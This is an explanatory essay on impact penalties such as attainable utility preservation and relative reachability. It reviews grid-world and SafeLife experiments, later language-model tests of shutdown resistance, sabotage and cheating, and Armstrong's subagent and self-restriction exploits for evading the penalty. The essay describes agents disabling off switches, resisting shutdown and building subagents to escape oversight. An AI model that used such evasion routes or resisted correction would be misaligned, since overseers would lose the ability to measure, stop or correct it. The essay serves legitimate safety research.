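The stepwise baseline also lets an agent keep power it gains later without further penalty. Suppose the robot borrows the key for one job, and having the key raises its attainable utility by 2. It receives a penalty of 2 when it picks up the key, which is part of the baseline from the next step on. Under an absolute penalty, it would be penalised another 2 for returning the key, because doing nothing would mean keeping it. Under the inaction baseline, it would instead be penalised 2 at every step until it returned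 the key. The stepwise baseline therefore gives the robot a reason to keep the key after the job, but no reason to resist an overseer who comes to take it.

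## What happened when such penalties were tested?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried several combinations of measure and baseline on simulated agents. Two studies used grids with a few dozen states and an off switch, and a third used a far larger game with no off switch. The agents in all three had no information about anything outside their game, whereas most of today's agents run on language models trained on a vast amount of text.

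### Seven agents in five small worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues put seven agents into five grids. An agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and in most grids it earned 1 for reaching a goal square. Each grid also contained something the agent ought not to do:

- In the crate world, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.
- In the person world, somebody paces across the route, and the agent removes them by bumping into them.
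- In the off-switch world, the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the run.
- In the vase world, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and might then put the vase back.
- In the pallet world, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent might block it.

The unwanted act took 2 points off an agent's hidden score. An agent that reached the goal square by wedging the crate therefore scored −1, less than it would have scored by doing nothing.

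The AUP agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about what the designers cared about. The penalty weight λ was 0.67 and the discount factor 0.996. Each agent learned its Q-values over 6,000 practice runs, moving at random for the first 4,000. The full version of AUP then used these values to plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. It penalised gains and losses alike, and used inaction rollouts with the stepwise baseline.

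Three variants each changed one of those choices, and a fourth used no planning model and compared only a single step. One of the other two agents used relative reachability with the never-acted baseline, and the other was an ordinary learner with no penalty.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decrease-only AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
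| AUP without a planning model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passed in the vase and pallet worlds because the bad behaviour there comes from badly designed penalties. Full AUP was the only agent to pass all five tests, but this doesn't show that penalties based on auxiliary goals are better than those based on reachable states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass them all too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, though they didn't run that version.

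### Why most of the agents disabled the switch

In the off-switch world, the run ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch, and the goal square is too far away to reach in that time. The agent passes the test if it leaves the switch alone and lets the run end with its task undone.

Full AUP passed because its inaction rollouts extended beyond the shutdown. At the ninth step, an agent that had disabled the switch could still pursue any of the 30 auxiliary goals, while an agent that had done nothing could pursue none.

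We can roughly calculate the agent's penalties. The study divided each penalty by the total attainable utility of doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still save itself. On that scale, the difference between running and being off is about 1, so the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.67. Reaching the goal square also ends the run, which adds another penalty of 0.67 and leaves only 0.33 of the reward. The whole plan earns about −0.34, while doing nothing earns 0.

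The version that penalised only decreases failed because it did not penalise disabling the switch, while the goal square still gave a reward of 0.33. Relative reachability also ignores increases, and it failed for the same reason.

The version without a planning model compared only one step, so its penalty was close to zero, as in the earlier example of a shutdown two steps away. In the starting-state version, the agent was already on at the reference point, so staying on changed very little.

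These last two versions left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Above that value, the penalty for ending the run is larger than the reward for reaching the goal square. An agent without a planning model then does not go to the goal square in any of the grids, so it accepts shutdown only because it has stopped pursuing the goal.

AUP with the never-acted baseline passed because the shutdown comes at a fixed time, whatever the agent does. None of the five grids includes a shutdown that responds to the agent's behaviour, which is this baseline's weak point.

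### The DeepMind test

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested the same design choices in their own grids and in an off-switch grid from Turner's work. As mentioned earlier, agents with decrease-only penalties disabled the switch, while agents with absolute penalties left it alone. This result came from the never-acted baseline and held for both relative reachability and AUP. The team had no stepwise results for this grid because their method of summing inaction rollouts assumed no randomness.

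*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about this work, notes that the results were consistent with predictions in the earlier forum comment that proposed the experiment. The finding is more convincing because it was predicted in advance and held for two different measures.

For each penalty in each grid, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, which affects how much we can conclude from the passes. With the decrease-only versions, the agent disabled the switch at all eight weights, which agrees with the earlier calculation that raising λ can't fix those versions.

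But the best possible result in the off-switch grid is an agent that lets the run end without doing its task. A penalty weighted heavily enough to stop an agent from doing anything would therefore earn a perfect score there. The result for Turner and colleagues' full AUP agent is more persuasive, because that agent used the same weight in all five grids and still did its task in the other four.

The choice of weights may also explain why the studies' results differ. In the DeepMind test, agents left the switch alone under every starting-state penalty, but in Turner and colleagues' test, an agent using AUP with that baseline disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents held back because disabling the switch is irreversible. Their search may instead have settled on heavy weights, since Turner and colleagues' agent also left the switch alone when λ was above 1.

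Krakovna and colleagues didn't treat the result as a simple win for absolute penalties, because of their worry that these can impede useful changes.

### One switch and no overseer

Turner and colleagues concluded that AUP agents are "significantly easier to correct". In these grids, though, an agent only had to leave the off-switch alone for two steps to be corrected. Touching the switch disabled it, and the agent had no other way to escape shutdown. Nobody was operating the switch, so no overseer could notice what the agent was doing, change her mind or be talked out of pressing it.

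The failures are more informative than the passes. A penalty that can't protect a switch in a grid with perfect information is unlikely to protect one in a factory. The failures are therefore a good reason to reject decrease-only penalties and single-step comparisons as protection against escape. Full AUP's pass confirms that its arithmetic works when the model is perfect and the danger falls within nine steps, but it gives little evidence about an agent that could mislead its overseers over several months.

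### SafeLife and the single auxiliary goal

In the crate world, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage the side effect, a result that mattered for later work. Turner and colleagues had expected that, if attainable utilities weren't correlated, they would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage it.

A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose wedging the crate puts half of all states out of reach, and a patient agent mainly cares whether it can reach the best state for each goal. Each random goal then has a one in two chance of being affected, so the chance that none of the five is affected is 1 in 32. If an action put only 1% of states out of reach, the chance that none of the five is affected would be about 95%. The result in the crate world may therefore depend on the world being so small that one crate can affect much of it.

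In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced it as a benchmark for side effects. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Small disturbances can spread in complicated ways.

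The agent earned reward either for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the existing green patterns. The side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed those patterns, compared with how they would have developed without the agent.

Turner and colleagues let the agent move randomly for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary goal because random rewards for every state would have taken far too long to learn in a world this size. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and another 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the harder tasks needed a slightly different schedule.

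The experiment compared AUP with an ordinary agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty. It also included a "naive" agent, which was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | The naive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
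| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in three of them it lost no reward. Its most impressive result was in the last task, where the naive penalty failed because cells changed on their own. AUP still disturbed less than half as many green cells there as PPO did. It needed modestly more computing time, at about eight hours per trial on a graphics processor compared with six for PPO.

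The size of the benefit is less certain. In a separate set of trials on the first task, the same AUP settings kept 98% of PPO's reward but still caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 27.8%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that results varied with the randomly generated levels. In the main comparison, they also tested agents on their training levels. When they gave the agent a new level for every run, one AUP setting could still greatly reduce side effects without reducing reward.

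Nobody had a good explanation for why a single goal worked. Turner and colleagues thought destroying a pattern probably makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal would be affected. But using four or eight goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what they had seen in the grids. AUP also learned faster than PPO once the penalty began, so they suspected the penalty was helping the agent learn its task. Some of the good results may therefore have had little to do with preserving the agent's abilities.

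SafeLife measured side effects but not resistance to correction, because the game had no off switch or overseer. Turner and colleagues used a version of AUP there that compares each action with doing nothing for just one step. They dropped the planning model, which would have been hard to supply for such a complicated game. This version has the best evidence of any form of AUP in a large world, but an agent using it had disabled the off switch in the small off-switch grid, where the one-step comparison failed.

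### Testing since 2020

Apart from a retest of Turner's revised formula, later experiments have mostly moved away from measuring changes in power. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a language-model agent with AUP, relative reachability or a penalty on empowerment. No frontier developer seems to have reported training a model with any of these penalties either, though developers publish only some of their training methods.

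The closest work on power itself uses text adventures. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which annotators labelled how each choice affects people and the player's power. The agents learned by trial and error, using a small language model to encode the text.

The benchmark's creators designed one agent that was penalised during training. A separate model checked whether each action was immoral, harmful or power-seeking, and training lowered the value of the actions it flagged. Mujtaba and colleagues' method instead shifts a trained agent's choices during play, without retraining it, using models that recognise particular kinds of behaviour.

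| Agent | Game points | Power score (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained with a penalty | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Shifted during play, half weight | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Shifted during play, full weight | 11.9 | 87.9 |

Applying the penalty during training removed about nine-tenths of the agent's power in excess of random play's and reduced its points by only 7%. Steering the agent during play lowered the power score further, but at full weight the agent earned no more points than random play. These results are encouraging for penalties in training, at least in games where winning doesn't require power.

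Power in these games is a tally of money, physical energy, social influence and effects on people's well-being. It doesn't measure what the player could do next, so a character who learned a guard's password might not score any higher. The method also needs people to label thousands of scenes, whereas AUP needs no such labels.

Overman and Bayati come closest to testing AUP's formula on language-model agents. For each of 300 real software problems, a coding agent proposed three solutions of differing thoroughness. On about half of the problems, the experimenters had secretly told the agent to put a flaw in the most thorough solution. A weaker model reviewed each solution ten times. The penalty used the least ambitious solution as its conservative action, and a rule adjusted λ during the experiment.

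Without the penalty, the system chose a flawed solution for 55% of the problems and solved 29%. With the penalty and a target of 5% flawed solutions, it chose a flawed solution for 5.0% and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the least ambitious solution would have solved 12%. The penalty therefore prevented most of the sabotage but also removed most of the benefit of a stronger agent, although some of the lost solutions may have been flawed.

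This penalty has the same form as AUP's but uses reviewers' opinions in place of attainable utilities. The system applies it when picking a solution, so the agent learns nothing from it. An action that greatly increased the agent's power would be penalised only if the reviewers scored it differently from the cautious option.

Other researchers do train language-model agents with penalties, but for breaking particular rules. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for completing system-administration and customer-service tasks and penalises it for breaking rules, for example by repeating a request that somebody has just refused. On its controlled tasks, the agents kept a high success rate and broke the rules in almost no runs. A program can check a log for repeated requests, but it would be much harder to check how much an action had changed what the agent could achieve, because that depends on actions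 the agent never took.

Attainable utility is hard to estimate, which is probably one reason AUP hasn't been applied to AI agents that use computers and the web. Even in SafeLife, learning the values for one goal took a million steps. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly tested finished agents instead of changing how they are trained. The paper also mentions POLAR, a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. This idea is close to relative reachability but is applied from outside the agent.

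Researchers can now test language models directly for the behaviour that the off-switch grids were meant to represent. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents' runs into shutdown tests. It cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which reports that unfinished tasks lead some frontier models to resist shutdown. *SysAdmin* (2026) looked for power-seeking in 2,800 tasks completed by frontier models. It flagged 51 of them (1.82%), and 40 remained after a check for false alarms. At that rate, an experiment with 100 tasks would contain only one or two cases, so showing that a penalty reduces power-seeking would take either thousands of tasks or situations that provoke it more often.

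Some newer methods address shutdown without measuring power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in grid environments to be indifferent to how long they would run. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and showed almost no preference for a longer run, so this method has also passed its test in a small environment.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. In its experiment, language models wrote code to pass a series of tests and faced shutdown if caught cheating. Prompting them to pursue the changed goal stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown, but they still cheated about 92% of the time, as they had before.

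## Could a capable agent gain power without raising the penalty?

A penalty on power could fail because it acts on a measured number rather than on power itself. Similarly, a language model that cheats on a coding test gets the marks without writing working code. If an agent benefits from power but loses reward when the number changes, it has a reason to look for plans that increase its power without changing the number. The agents in the grids and in SafeLife were probably too simple to find such plans, but a more capable agent could search through many more plans.

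Suppose the factory robot has three plans. It can deliver its one crate, which earns 0.81 and leaves its measured power unchanged. It can openly take over every warehouse in the city, which earns 8 and raises its measured power by 5. Or it can take over the warehouses in a roundabout way, which earns 7 and leaves its measured power unchanged. With no penalty, the robot does best with the open takeover. At λ = 1, the open takeover is worth 3 after the penalty, while the roundabout one is still worth 7. The roundabout takeover is worth 7 at any λ, so raising λ will never make delivering the crate the robot's best plan.

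Writing about his own method in 2020, Turner argued that agents usually gain power because it helps them achieve their goals. If designers select hard for plans that achieve a goal without any measured gain in power, he wrote, they shouldn't be surprised to get plans that exploit the measurement.

### Survival as a yardstick

His test case is the survival goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. He thinks it is a pretty good stand-in for power. Escaping an imminent shutdown raises the survival score. Hoarding resources also raises it, because an agent with plenty of resources is usually harder to stop.

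Suppose a robot would have a one in ten chance of being shut down at each step even if it did all it could to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility for survival is about 4.7. The robot then stockpiles batteries and leaves copies of its software around the building, which cuts the chance of shutdown to one in a hundred. Its attainable utility rises to about 9.1, so the penalty before scaling is more than 4. Turner thinks that if the comparison looked a week ahead instead of one step, the survival goal would correctly penalise the AI's behaviour in all the classic catastrophe stories.

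In his counterexample, the robot builds a machine that monitors it. The machine does nothing unless the robot starts acting purely to survive, in which case it restores the original chance of shutdown. The robot's attainable utility for survival is then 4.7 with or without the batteries and copies, so the penalty is 0. In practice the robot spends its time on crates, so the machine never intervenes and the robot keeps all its advantages.

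The robot never actually pursues survival alone, so it can ruin its prospects in that imaginary case without affecting anything it is trying to do.

The survival score can also miss gains in power when the agent uses no trick. With a discount factor of 0.9, the score can't exceed 10, and a robot with a one in a thousand chance of shutdown at each step already scores 9.9. If that robot then took charge of the factory's payroll, locks and hiring, the penalty would be at most 0.1.

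### Using the agent's own goal

Turner's first revision measures power by the primary reward instead of by auxiliary goals. He reasons that an agent seeks power to better achieve its own goal. An agent rewarded for delivering crates might greatly increase its ability to deliver them while keeping its survival score steady, but the revised measure would count that increase.

One possible gap is that the agent maximises primary reward minus a penalty, rather than primary reward alone, and perhaps its ability to do so could grow without raising the penalty. Turner replies that the penalty only subtracts, so the most penalised reward an agent can get is never more than the most primary reward it can get. Limiting how much primary reward the agent can get therefore also limits how much penalised reward it can get.

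A reader of the revision doubted that the idea makes sense, asking how anyone can optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose his job if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The reader asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. Turner agreed these were good questions but didn't answer them. They matter because the measure has to assign a number to each step, and there is no agreed list of which ones should count.

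His second revision leaves immediate reward out of the penalty. Suppose crates arrive in the bay without end and the robot can earn 1 on every step by unloading one. Unloading a crate now has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while idling has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Penalising this difference would punish the robot for doing its job. But the robot's power hasn't changed, because it can expect 10 from the next step onwards either way. Turner therefore compares only what the agent could earn from the next step onwards. He accepts that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe, since the penalty no longer applies to it.

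He also changed the scaling, so that the formula divides by what the agent would lose by idling for one step. Finally, he dropped the penalty on losses, because an agent already has a reason to protect its ability to earn primary reward. The result is

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s_a$ is the next state if the agent takes action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ is the next state if it does nothing. In words, the agent gets its primary reward, minus λ times a fraction. The top of the fraction is how much more primary reward the agent could earn in future after acting than after idling, or zero if it could earn less. The bottom is the cost of idling. If idling costs nothing, the agent simply idles.

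### The retest in the off-switch world

Turner tested the revised formula in the off-switch world. With the earlier one-step version of AUP, the agent had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, but with the new formula it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. That looks like a large improvement, since a much lighter penalty now stops the agent from disabling the switch.

The factory robot's penalty for disabling its off switch is no larger than its penalty for an ordinary step towards the bay. Suppose the robot is three moves from the bay, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no shutdown due. Setting off instead of idling raises its future reward from 0.81 to 0.9, and idling would lose it 0.081. The penalty is λ × 0.09/0.081, or about 1.11λ. Now suppose an overseer is about to switch the robot off. Disabling the switch raises its future reward from 0 to 0.81, and idling would lose it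 0.729, so the penalty is again about 1.11λ.

The penalty in the retest also came from the agent's steps towards the goal, since it incurred none for finishing the level. We would expect a threshold of about one-eighth if the agent lost roughly λ on each of eight steps towards a reward of 1. Above that threshold, the penalties would outweigh the reward, so the agent would presumably also stay put in a level of the same length with no switch. As with the earlier version, it may have accepted shutdown only because it had given up on the task. Turner left open whether the formula would encourage mild behaviour in richer worlds, and suggested experiments to find out.

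### Building a subagent

In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong described another way round AUP in a series of forum posts. His first example, in *Appendix*, is a long corridor with glowing squares in alcoves along one side. An agent that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the agent can reach only by teleporting, so moving nearer to a glowing square counts as gaining power. The agent earns its primary reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end of the corridor.

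The agent starts two moves from a glowing square. A heavy penalty works so far. It makes the agent zigzag down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square, and press the blue button without ever learning to teleport.

Then Armstrong puts some spare parts within the agent's reach. The agent builds a second robot beside it, staying two moves from a glowing square throughout, so the penalty remains at zero. After that it does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks to a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and presses it. The agent does better this way if the walk would have taken it at least three turns longer than building the robot. Armstrong added in the comments that if the agent itself had to be on the button, the second robot could carry it there.

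*In theory*, a later post in the series, gives a more general argument. The penalty for building a subagent depends on how well the agent could do on each auxiliary goal afterwards if it pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent can therefore build a subagent that pursues the primary reward but dismantles itself if the agent ever switches to an auxiliary goal. The agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal are then the same as if it had built nothing, so the penalty for creating the subagent is zero. Since the agent never switches, the subagent continues to pursue the primary reward.

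In this argument, building the subagent is a single action. In practice it would take many steps, and a half-finished subagent might well change what its builder could achieve. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could avoid this by settling how the subagent will behave before building the rest of it. He has no general proof and calls this the part of his argument most open to criticism. In the comments on *Appendix*, a reader suggested that some auxiliary goals would benefit from having two agents, so building a second one would raise the penalty. Armstrong replied that even if most subagents would affect the measurement, the agent only has to be clever enough to build one that doesn't.

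### Giving up control

The subagent helps the agent avoid the penalty only if the agent doesn't fully control it. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong points out that if the subagent obeyed every order, its abilities would count towards the agent's attainable utility and raise the penalty. The agent's lack of full control is bad for the overseers, who could switch off the agent they know about and leave the subagent running.

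An obvious fix is to add the subagent's power to the agent's. Armstrong objects that designers would first have to define a subagent, and that the helper might be nothing like a robot. It could be a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn as it passed a red button, but a robot programmed only to go straight ahead cannot turn either.

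Armstrong thinks the problem arises because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, not because of subagents. The agent can therefore evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions. In one of his grid examples, the agent starts eight moves from a red button and is penalised for getting any closer. The direct route to its reward takes nine moves but passes the button, while a winding route that keeps its distance takes 28. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.39 by the direct route and 0.05 by the winding one. A subagent could take the direct route, but the agent could also take it alone if it first made itself unable to turn while walking. It would then pass the button without being able to reach it.

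After this, the agent still doesn't press the red button. But the original penalty was meant to stop it from being *able* to press the button, and now the agent only has a reason not to. This difference matters most when the ability itself is dangerous. An agent that could disable every off switch in the building, but has bound itself not to do so when pursuing certain goals, is much more dangerous than one that never had the ability.

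### Which penalties survive

How much a subagent undermines a penalty depends on the baseline and on what the penalty measures. The table gives Armstrong's results for a stepwise baseline that looks one step ahead and for the baseline in which the agent never acted.

| What the penalty counts | Doing nothing at this step | Never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Subagent removes the penalty | Penalty holds |
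| Losses of the agent's own power | Subagent removes the penalty | Penalty holds |
| Gains in the agent's own power | Subagent removes the penalty | Subagent removes most of it |

The stepwise baseline does worst because the agent can stay idle once the subagent exists. But it was also the only one of the three usual baselines that reliably counted resistance to shutdown as a gain in power. Designers who switch to the never-acted baseline to restrain subagents again have an agent that may lose reward for accepting a correction. Looking further ahead with inaction rollouts helps somewhat, because the comparison then includes what the subagent does while the agent is idle. The subagent must then keep the agent's measured power near the baseline, much as under the never-acted baseline.

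In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. For example, if an agent gave its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, it would lose the ability to reach the red button, and a penalty on losses would apply. He therefore thinks that subagents damage AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability was meant to make sure the agent kept enough of it. A commenter on the post replied that the two methods formally have the same flaw, since both allow excess power. That seems right, and it means that relative reachability is no safer here, as it never penalised gains.

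Penalising both gains and losses in power makes evasion harder but not impossible. Armstrong compares the penalty to a rule that he should carry little cash without losing the ability to get more. He could spend the cash and keep a bank card. Similarly, an agent could hold its measured power at the required level while a subagent did the work.

Naiff and Goel also see the subagent as one example of a more general problem, since an agent could instead persuade a human to act for it. They add that a powerful agent has so many actions available that it could often do something drastic and still be able to reach most states. And because the agent calculates the penalty with its own model of the world, it might alter the model so that a drastic plan appears mild. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because false reward only improves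 the agent's score, while a false estimate of its impact also frees it to pursue its goal in the real world.

### The same objection to the revised formula

Turner expected his revision to rule out Armstrong's examples. To cancel the penalty permanently, the agent would need to build a subagent that made acting and doing nothing equally useful for the agent's primary goal. He argued that this would destroy the agent's own ability to pursue that goal, so it would have no reason to build one. A reader pointed out that this was a mistake, because the actions in the formula are those of the original agent. The subagent could cripple the original agent, so that nothing it did made any difference, and then pursue the primary goal without restraint.

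In private correspondence that Turner published with the revision, Armstrong then showed how the agent might build the subagent without penalty. Suppose the robot earns reward for crates no matter who delivers them, and it needs three steps to build a subagent that will deliver one crate on every step for ever. Working on this step leaves two steps of building and a future reward of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, while idling leaves three steps and a future reward of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The difference of 0.81 counts as a gain in power, so building is penalised at first.

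Now suppose the robot first builds a rule into the subagent's design. If the subagent is finished on time, it will hold the robot back and do nothing for one step before starting on the crates. If it is finished one step late, it will start at once. Working on the subagent during this step leaves two steps of building and one of waiting, while idling leaves three steps of building and no waiting. Both are worth 7.29, so the gap is zero, and it stays zero at every step as long as the robot keeps working. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing for ever and incurs no more penalties, so the evasion delays it by only one step.

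Measuring power by the primary goal instead of survival doesn't prevent this trick. The formula's baseline is what would happen if the agent paused, and the agent has arranged in advance for a pause to be harmless.

### What Turner conceded

Armstrong later wrote that the fundamental issue is that the agent can arbitrarily restrict its own future actions, which lets it redefine its attainable utility. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. In the comments on *Appendix*, he had already called the gap between measured power and real power the main open challenge for impact measures.

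Turner was less willing to give up on the method. He wrote that people had often announced that some problem doomed AUP, and it had usually turned out to be a design choice he could fix, so he would be surprised if this one proved insurmountable. Armstrong replied that people had often announced an impact measure that would work, and he had always found a way to break it. The two track records don't settle much, but Armstrong's side has an advantage, because one successful attack is enough to defeat a safety measure for a very capable agent. Turner accepted that the problem's survival through all his revisions was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the others.

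He told one commenter that he didn't think the revised formula was safe for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, and that nobody should put it in one. At the end of the series he gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. He gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks when the agent is less capable than people.

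Another reader suspected that the problem comes from modelling an agent as something outside its world, whose choices remain free whatever happens there. Turner found this plausible, and it was part of why he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) studies agents that are part of the world they act on. To such an agent, its own future self is part of the environment, which it can build, trust or constrain. AUP's formula assumes that the agent's future self can always pursue whichever goal the calculation uses, which is false in Armstrong's examples.

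### Attempts at a repair

One reader suggested comparing each action with a random one instead of with doing nothing, so that an idle agent would no longer match its baseline exactly. The reader soon realised that an agent with many possible actions could evade this by arranging for most of them to leave the subagent free. A commenter on Armstrong's summary post considered removing the comparison and penalising how well the agent could do on a goal in absolute terms. He thought this would give the agent a reason to stop any human nearby from becoming too good at that goal. In his view, the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish between a subagent and a person. He noted that when a couple's son breaks a vase, people decide who is responsible by considering many things, including the son's age, that a short formula leaves out.

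Another idea is to give the agent a reason to keep its subagents under control. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a car factory in which the agent can build a second assembly line run by a subagent. One type of subagent stops when the agent sends it a signal, another never stops, and the two cost the same. If the agent has built the stoppable type, it sends the signal after people press the stop button, although the line makes ten more petrol cars before it halts. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that, where resources are limited and the future is uncertain, a penalty for losing flexibility would lead an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect.

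Armstrong's agent has nearly the opposite incentive, since it benefits from letting its subagent go. The two cases are compatible because the first agent has a reason to keep its options open, while Armstrong's has a reason to appear weak. But Turner's revision removed the penalty on losses, which had given an agent one reason to keep control of what it builds. An agent's ability to stop its subagents also helps the overseers only if they can still stop the agent.

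Nayebi handles subagents by requiring that anything the agent builds also respect shutdown commands. His separate term for the off switch measures whether pressing it would still shut the agent down, so an agent couldn't satisfy that term just by weakening itself. He claims to guarantee that, even when agents create other agents, the probability of failure stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned each term. He acknowledges that this moves the difficulty to learning the terms accurately. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever break the rules, although it is possible to check an agent over a limited period.

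Overman and Bayati use evaluators' scores, so an agent can't lower its penalty just by restricting itself. It could still gain by misleading the evaluators.

### Does an agent try to reduce its penalty?

Turner has since added a warning to his posts on AUP that they treat a reward function as if it specified the agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. He sees reward as closer to a setting that controls how strongly each experience changes the system during training. On this view, reward shapes what the system becomes, but the trained system need not have reward as a goal at all.

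The argument about gaming is weaker in one respect for a system trained with an AUP penalty. Armstrong's agent works out its future penalties and designs a subagent to cancel them. A trained system might never think about the penalty, just as people who learned good manners by being scolded don't keep calculating how to avoid a scolding. It might just have learned a habit of not seeking power.

But the hope that the penalty will work rests on the same assumption, that reward fixes an agent's goals. Turner argued for the revised formula on the grounds that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. If reward doesn't fix an agent's goals, subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't guarantee that the incentive to gain power goes away. Training can also go wrong without the agent scheming about its penalty. If the agent happens on a plan that earns a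 lot of reward while its measured power stays the same, training will strengthen whatever produced that plan.

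## How heavily should changes in power be penalised?

Designers have to choose the penalty weight λ, which sets how much primary reward the agent will give up to avoid a given change in power. If λ is too small, the agent makes large changes for small rewards, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. No value of λ can deter a gain in power that the measure doesn't detect.

The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to choose partly because changes in attainable utility have no natural unit. If the designers raise the auxiliary reward for running the press from 1 to 100 per step, the best way to pursue that goal stays the same, but every difference in attainable utility for it becomes a hundred times larger. The scale of the primary reward is arbitrary too. Turner and colleagues prove that designers who multiply it by some number can keep the agent's behaviour the same by multiplying λ by that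 number as well. We therefore can't judge how cautious an agent is from a λ of 0.1 without knowing the scale of both rewards. Lindner and colleagues say that λ has to convert units as well as set the trade-off between the primary reward and the penalty.

### Dividing by what the agent could already achieve

AUP deals with the auxiliary units by dividing the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing for a step:

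$$\text{reward received} = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

For the factory robot beside the press, the denominator is 9 + 7.29 = 16.29. Dividing by this reduces the penalty for driving into the press from 9.81 to 0.60, and the penalty for the first step of the detour from 0.9 to 0.055. If both auxiliary goals gave a reward of 100 per step instead of 1, the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor and the fractions would stay the same.

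Part of the arbitrariness remains. Suppose the designers add 1 to the reward for every step under both goals, whatever the robot does. The same behaviour is still best under each goal and the differences between Q-values don't change, but each Q-value rises by 10. The bottom of the fraction becomes 36.29, so the crash's penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.27. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem because that penalty depends only on differences between Q-values, but the designers then have to decide which action is mild.

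The discount factor also affects the size of the penalty. In the grid experiments, low discount factors led to a substantial penalty just for moving about, because an impatient agent's prospects depend heavily on where it is standing. In the factory, the crash's penalty is about 11 times that of the first step of the detour when γ is 0.9, and about 100 times when γ is 0.99. A higher discount factor therefore makes it much easier to find a λ that forbids the crash and permits the detour.

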